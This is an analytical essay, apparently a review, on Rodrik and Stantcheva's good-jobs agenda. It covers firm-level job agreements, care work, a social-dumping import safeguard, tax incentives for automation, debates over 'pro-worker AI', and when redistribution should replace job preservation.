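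For example, a machine shop might promise 30 mid-salary jobs within two years but have created only 12 after one year because it cannot find technicians. The agency could arrange a training course and lower the target to 24. If similar shops nearby easily met their targets, the agency would press this one to explain its shortfall. Under Rodrik's plan, a firm would lose public support if it failed to report, reported fraudulently, or persistently fell short of what comparable firms had achieved.

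These penalties may be too weak. Firms have a reason to understate what they can do, and comparisons will expose them only if enough similar firms take part and some of them try hard. But Rodrik stresses how much small firms differ. An agency also cannot take back a road it has built or training it has given a firm's workers, whereas DARPA can stop funding a project. The agency would do better to provide help in stages, with the most valuable part after the firm has started hiring.

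Rodrik would make some of these obligations compulsory once voluntary programs had shown what firms can achieve. But firms that volunteer are likely to be better managed or more willing to change than the rest, so their results may be a poor guide to what a government can demand of all firms.

### From factories to services

In 2022, Rodrik argued that factories could no longer supply enough good jobs, even where industrial policy succeeds. In South Korea, manufacturing's share of output rose from 20 to 29 percent between 1990 and 2018, after adjusting for prices, but its share of employment fell from 26 to 17 percent. Korean factories became more competitive partly by using robots and other labor-saving machines. In the United States, manufacturing provides less than 9 percent of jobs. A good-jobs policy therefore has to reach services such as retail, hospitality and care, where most firms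 are small and sell locally.

Good jobs are hard to create in long-term care. Demand is growing as the population ages, but pay is low and many home-care aides are not allowed to do simple tasks such as changing a bandage. Drawing on the work of the economist Paul Osterman, Rodrik suggests giving aides more training and responsibility, along with digital tools that help them notice changes in a patient's condition. Better care could reduce hospital stays and staff turnover, and the savings could pay for higher wages.

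The WorkAdvance trial shows why the jobs themselves need to change. Among the Ohio provider's trainees who found work in its target industries, the most common job was personal care aide, an occupation with average earnings of only about $13,000 a year. Training more people for such jobs will not turn them into middle-class jobs. Higher productivity may not either, because when an aide keeps a patient out of the hospital, most of the savings go to the insurer, not the agency that employs her. Public insurers such as Medicaid would have to pass on some of the savings through higher payments, and the agencies would have to spend that money on wages. Rodrik acknowledges that there is less evidence on policies for services than for manufacturing.

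### A safeguard against unfair imports

If good jobs make a firm's products more expensive, the firm may lose customers to foreign competitors with lower standards. Rodrik and Stantcheva think higher productivity is the main protection against this. They also propose a procedure against "social dumping," their term for imports that gain an advantage from violations of workers' rights. Low wages abroad would not be enough to justify restricting imports.

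The procedure starts with a public investigation into whether the imports threaten a domestic labor standard or a widely held social norm. Investigators then hear from everyone affected, including consumer groups, companies that use the imported goods, and exporters who sell to the country in question, and determine whether these groups broadly support a restriction. Ordinary anti-dumping cases focus on whether foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices and harm domestic producers. Under this procedure, a domestic producer would also need support from companies that could lose money from the restriction.

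Rodrik and Stantcheva expect this requirement to stop most ordinary protectionism. An importer of cheap shirts will object to a tariff that only helps local shirtmakers, but will find it embarrassing to defend shirts made with forced labor. This reasoning is plausible for notorious abuses, but less so for violations that few consumers know about, because importers can oppose those restrictions without much risk to their reputation.

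France would also have to act through the EU, and according to the chapter by Blanchard and colleagues, the procedure would be fully compatible with world trade rules only if the EU negotiated a new agreement at the World Trade Organization. It is unclear how many jobs the safeguard would protect. China's low wages would not have qualified the imports that did so much damage to American factory towns, but its ban on independent unions might have, depending on whether investigators treated the right to form a union as a norm that Americans widely share.

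## Labor-friendly innovation: can technology be steered toward workers?

Training and business support will achieve little if new machines keep taking over the jobs these programs create. Rodrik and Stantcheva therefore want governments to encourage labor-friendly technology, which lets workers do more or creates new tasks for them instead of taking over their existing ones. The argument has four premises: that firms and inventors have a real choice about technology, that they favor automation too much, that officials can recognize labor-friendly technology in advance, and that policy can change what firms develop and use.

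### Is the direction of technology a choice?

In 2016, Elon Musk announced that Tesla would build its Model 3 in a fully automated factory, code-named Alien Dreadnought, that would turn raw materials into finished cars. By mid-2018 the automation was failing and Tesla was close to financial collapse. Musk conceded that "humans are under-rated," and the company had to set up a new assembly line full of human workers.

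Rodrik and Stantcheva take the case to show that firms can make the same product in different ways and that business leaders can put too much faith in machines. They draw on the late economist Anthony Atkinson, who argued in 2015 that society should not leave the direction of technological change to firms and innovators alone. The usual advice is to teach workers the skills that new technology demands, but inventors could also design technology for the skills workers already have. For example, diagnostic software could let a nurse do work that used to require a doctor.

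Tesla is an odd example for advocates of government action, because the mistake lost the company money and the company corrected it. Employing more people was also the more profitable choice. The harder case is a machine that is profitable for the firm but harms people outside it.

Broader evidence suggests that technology does not always work against the middle. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. Until 1980, much of the new work was in skilled factory and office jobs. After that, it shifted toward professional, technical and managerial jobs, which often require far more education. This history makes the present direction look less inevitable, though it does not prove that anyone chose the change.

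Whether AI helps workers depends largely on how employers use it. Acemoglu and his coauthors describe an AI assistant that guides custodial workers through their tasks, developed with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities. They compare it with the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the underlying technology is much the same, but that designers meant the assistant to give workers more autonomy and the app, apparently, to control them. If so, funding different inventions may matter less than influencing how employers use the technology.

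### Do firms automate too much?

So-so technology replaces workers but is only slightly more productive than they were. Suppose a firm pays a worker $100 to do a task, and the worker's time would be worth the same elsewhere. The job is also worth $10 to other people, through the good-job externality. If a machine can do the task for $97, the firm saves $3 by using it. Society saves the same $3 but loses the $10 benefit, so it ends up $7 worse off.

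A machine that does the task for $40 also eliminates the $10 benefit, but it saves $60, so society gains $50. A $10 charge for removing the job would lead the firm to reject the $97 machine, which is a social loss, and still buy the $40 one. In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (AI Frontiers, 2026), the economist Benjamin Jones reaches a similar conclusion about workers' incomes, that automation can be good for workers, but only if it vastly outperforms them.

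The result depends on what the worker would do if she lost the job. In a depressed town, her time might be worth only $20 elsewhere. After subtracting the benefit to others, doing the task by hand would then cost society $10, so even the $40 machine would be wasteful. She could keep her job by accepting lower pay, unless a wage floor prevented it.

Taxes can make so-so technology profitable even when a job has no wider benefits. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labor at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 percent. They put the rate on equipment and software at about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. If taxes make up $25 of the worker's $100 cost but only $5 of the machine's $97, then without taxes the worker would cost $75 and the machine $92. The firm buys the machine because of the tax difference,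 and society wastes $17.

The 2017 reform let firms deduct the full cost of equipment immediately instead of over several years. This provision began to phase out in 2023, but in 2025 Congress made it permanent and restored the immediate deduction for domestic research, including software development. American law has therefore moved further from the equal treatment that Acemoglu and his coauthors recommend.

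The tax gap is a distortion, but closing it by raising taxes on all equipment would discourage labor-friendly technology, such as an electrician's diagnostic tool, as well as automation. Cutting taxes on wages would avoid that problem, but the government would need to find the money elsewhere.

Rodrik and Stantcheva give three other reasons for a bias toward automation. Public research programs prioritize goals such as defense and green technology, but not employment. Venture capitalists look for quick returns, so they may pass over innovations with long-term or wider social benefits. Where workers have little say, managers can introduce so-so technology without their consent. Rodrik adds that investors and engineers in a few cities tend to share ideas about what progress looks like.

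These reasons are weaker than the tax argument. Impatient investors may reject slow, expensive automation projects as readily as labor-friendly ones. Rodrik and Stantcheva also concede that workers with more power might block useful inventions.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that a firm can profit from automation that wastes resources when its workers earn more than they could elsewhere. Suppose a worker costs a firm $100 but could earn only $80 elsewhere. Replacing her with a $90 machine saves the firm $10, but the machine uses $10 more in resources than her time is worth. The firm gains only because it no longer pays the $20 premium. The three economists cite evidence that firms do target automation at tasks where workers earn such premiums.

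This helps answer the economist Joshua Gans, one of their sharpest critics. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, Gans argues that anyone who wants to promote certain technologies should first identify what the market prices wrongly, as economists did with pollution. Unequal taxes and wage premiums both meet that standard, but the claim that AI developers are captive to an ideology of building machines that surpass people at everything does not. Acemoglu and his coauthors also admit that nobody has an authoritative estimate of how much AI investment goes into automation, and they rely on anecdotal evidence.

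### Can officials recognize labor-friendly technology in advance?

Rodrik's yardsticks from 2022 favor technology that augments what workers with intermediate skills can do, expands the range of tasks they can perform, helps them adapt services to individual customers, and increases their share of the value they help produce. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson instead sort technology into five types:

| What the technology does | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor's share of income |
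|---|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at existing tasks | Electric cable stripper instead of a hand tool | Rises or falls | Little change |
| Makes existing machines better | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Rises or falls | Little change |
| Automates tasks | Cable-installing robot | Falls | Falls |
| Creates new tasks | Fiber-optic networks | Rises | Rises |
| Lets less expert workers do expert tasks | Blood oximeter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Rises or falls |

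They think only the creation of new tasks is unambiguously good for workers. Giving nurses diagnostic software, a model case for Rodrik and Stantcheva, has mixed effects by this standard because the nurses then compete with doctors. Gans objects that universal education would have mixed effects too, since teaching everyone to read reduced the pay advantage of the few who already could.

He is right that a standard that allows no worker to lose is too strict to guide policy. Rodrik and Stantcheva's focus on the middle class is more useful here, because it lets officials count the nurse's gain as a success even if some doctors earn less. But spreading expertise can make middle-class jobs worse. Ride-hailing apps, for example, made it unnecessary for drivers to know a city's streets. The number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by around 60 percent between 2000 and 2018, while their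 earnings fell relative to the average.

A deeper problem is that a technology's effect on jobs also depends on what customers do. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, gives the example of fertilizer, which makes farmworkers more productive without automating any of their tasks. People do not eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers. Cash machines automated part of a bank teller's job but helped teller employment by increasing demand for branches. The iPhone was not meant to replace tellers, yet mobile banking reduced the need for branches and their staff.

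If a tool halves the labor needed to make each unit of a product, employment in making it rises only if sales more than double. Officials can sometimes estimate how sales will respond to a lower price, but effects on other industries are harder to foresee. They could hardly have predicted how a new phone would affect bank branches.

Even after firms adopt a technology, researchers can disagree about its effects. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo studied 55,390 French manufacturers, of which 598 bought robots between 2010 and 2015. The buyers added jobs, but their competitors lost more, so employment in the industry fell overall. Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied a wider range of automated machinery in French manufacturing from 1994 to 2015 and found that it increased employment in plants, firms and whole industries, even for unskilled workers. The industry-wide gain was clear only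 where firms faced international competition.

The studies may disagree partly because they cover different machines and periods. But both suggest that automation can help a firm take business from its rivals. Workers at French rivals may then lose their jobs, though France may gain if the rivals are abroad. A subsidized firm could therefore truthfully report that its new technology had created jobs, even if employment in France as a whole fell.

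Anton Korinek, who studied the question with Joseph Stiglitz, explains in INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* that the effect of an innovation depends on whether it complements workers, how much of the gain goes to labor, how strongly demand responds to lower prices, and whether the affected workers are already well off. These criteria are a better guide than asking whether a tool "augments" people, but applying them requires forecasts that will often be wrong.

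Officials will be best at steering technology toward workers in narrow cases. For example, a Chinese delivery platform added a chatbot that converts speech to text and back, so couriers with hearing impairments could communicate with customers by phone. The tool closed the gap between their customer reviews and those of other couriers. It clearly helped these couriers, regardless of its effect on the total number of delivery jobs.

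### Which policies could change the direction?

In their chapter for Blanchard and colleagues, Rodrik and Stantcheva admit there is "little research" on whether such policies work, so their proposals are best read as experiments.

The most straightforward proposal is to review the tax system for excessive incentives to automate. Officials could tax workers and machines more equally without judging individual inventions. Rodrik and Stantcheva would also add job criteria to tax incentives for research. So-so innovations would get the least favorable treatment, and those that augment low- and medium-skilled workers or create new tasks would get the most favorable. This would be harder to administer, because a company could describe almost any project as helping workers and officials would have to decide whether to believe it.

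Before setting priorities for public spending on innovation, a government applying a "prospective employment test" would consider how the resulting technologies were likely to affect jobs. Rodrik and Stantcheva say employment plays virtually no direct role in the EU's choice of innovation projects, and they suggest using part of an EU investment fund to experiment with labor-friendly technology. The French robot studies show that such a test would have to include jobs at competing firms as well as at the firms that adopt the technology.

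In 2022, Rodrik proposed a new American research agency called ARPA-W, where the W stands for workers. It would fund early-stage technologies that complement people with intermediate skills. The agency could correct some wrong guesses by revising milestones, as DARPA does. But if a tool turned out to replace workers, the agency could only stop funding it, and employers could keep using what the researchers had already developed.

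The government has more influence over how technology is used when it is the customer. Public insurance programs paid 43 percent of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson suggest that Medicare and Medicaid could set payments for care by nurse practitioners who use AI tools. In 2009, Congress introduced payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic health records, and the share of hospitals using them rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent within a decade. That is a precedent for changing hospitals' use of technology quickly, though not for steering it toward workers.

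Their nine proposals also include grants and prizes for pro-worker AI, more AI expertise in government, antitrust enforcement and a stronger voice for workers. They would loosen occupational licensing so that workers with better tools can take on more tasks, and give people more control over how their expertise is used to train AI. Gans calls the package a "laundry list" with no obvious connection to a particular market failure. That criticism is fair for some items, but not for tax reform. Tadepalli thinks the policies that change market incentives are coherent but really redistribution. But if a tax difference no longer led the firm to buy the $97 machine, society would have more in total.

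Critics also doubt that governments know enough to choose among technologies. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues that private firms are better placed to spot promising technologies, and that planning around today's jobs could prevent new kinds of jobs from emerging. This is a stronger argument against restrictions than against a research agency, since firms could still develop technologies that ARPA-W rejected.

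In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), Acemoglu argues that democratic institutions should decide the direction of a technology that will shape everyone's future. That is a good reason to give the public a say, but it does not help officials predict which tools will create jobs.

### What AI agents change

In *Two Models for Agentic AI*, Acemoglu (2025) contrasts AI advisers that support human decisions with autonomous agents that could speed up the displacement of workers. He and his coauthors argued in 2026 that AI would often be better at collaborating than at automating. An adviser can be useful even if it makes mistakes, while a machine that works alone has to be almost flawless.

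That argument gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable, and Rodrik's own experience shows how fast this is happening. In *To Work for Us, AI Must Not Think for Us* (2026), he writes that AI can find data, run statistical tests and interpret the results in less than half an hour, a job that would take a research assistant several days. An agent this productive is more like the $40 machine than the $97 one. It may still put the assistant out of work, but the objection to so-so technology no longer applies to it.

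Rodrik nevertheless thinks AI could do the most for people with the fewest skills. It can give a junior customer-service agent the benefit of senior colleagues' experience, or help a craftsman offer more demanding services. In another column, Rodrik (2026), he worries that companies will use technology to tighten control over workers instead of giving them more responsibility. He cites Uber and Amazon, which he says kept most of the gains from digital platforms and automated warehouses.

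By April he thought the risk that people would stop thinking for themselves was a greater danger than job loss. He drew on a model by Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which people who solve problems also add to the knowledge that others use. If AI gives them good enough answers, they learn less and their shared knowledge shrinks. In the extreme case it disappears, although the model can also produce better outcomes.

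This complicates the criteria for labor-friendly technology. A tool that lets a beginner perform like an expert meets most of them, but if she never learns the work herself, it may leave her without the career ladder that a good job is supposed to provide. Rodrik wants professional norms and new regulation to limit how much thinking people hand over to AI. In *The Five Stages of AI Grief*, published in November, Rodrik (2026) no longer assumes that insight, imagination and humor will remain exclusively human, but he still holds that firms, professions and governments can decide what role AI plays.

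### When to redistribute instead

In the example, keeping a job worth $10 to others makes sense only while a machine costs more than $90. Preserving the job wastes $50 if the machine costs $40, and $85 if it costs $5. As AI gets cheaper, letting it do the work and sharing the proceeds becomes the better choice.

Korinek and Stiglitz's research supports doing both in sequence. Korinek recommends steering AI toward uses that complement workers now, because most people depend on wages and societies need time to adjust. If machines eventually do almost everything for less than it costs a person to live, he favors phasing out work gradually. Governments could then provide a basic income that grows with non-labor income, or give the public a stake in AI companies. He would start building these institutions now, before wages collapse.

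Jobs also provide identity, status and company, which a payment does not replace. Rodrik points out that losing a job reduces people's well-being several times as much as the lost income would explain. This is a reason to phase out jobs slowly and to keep some that machines could do more cheaply. But much of this non-monetary benefit goes to the workers themselves, who may accept lower pay to keep it, so it does not justify an unlimited subsidy to their employers.

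How soon redistribution should take over depends on when AI will be able to do many work tasks reliably and how strongly the economy will create new jobs. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, uses these two questions in its map of the debate, which places Korinek among the "alarmed" and Acemoglu among the "patient." In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (2026), which the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation, Acemoglu predicts that AI will be able to fully replace less than 5 percent of work over the next ten years.

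Acemoglu bases this partly on the idea that AI's impressive results in areas such as coding are limited to laboratory conditions. That is already hard to reconcile with Rodrik's account of his own research. Companies may still take years to reorganize around AI, which would leave time for steering. But the payments company Block announced in February 2026 that it was cutting its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because AI tools meant it needed fewer people. If a research agency takes a decade to produce its first useful tools, they could come too late for many of the workers they were meant to help.
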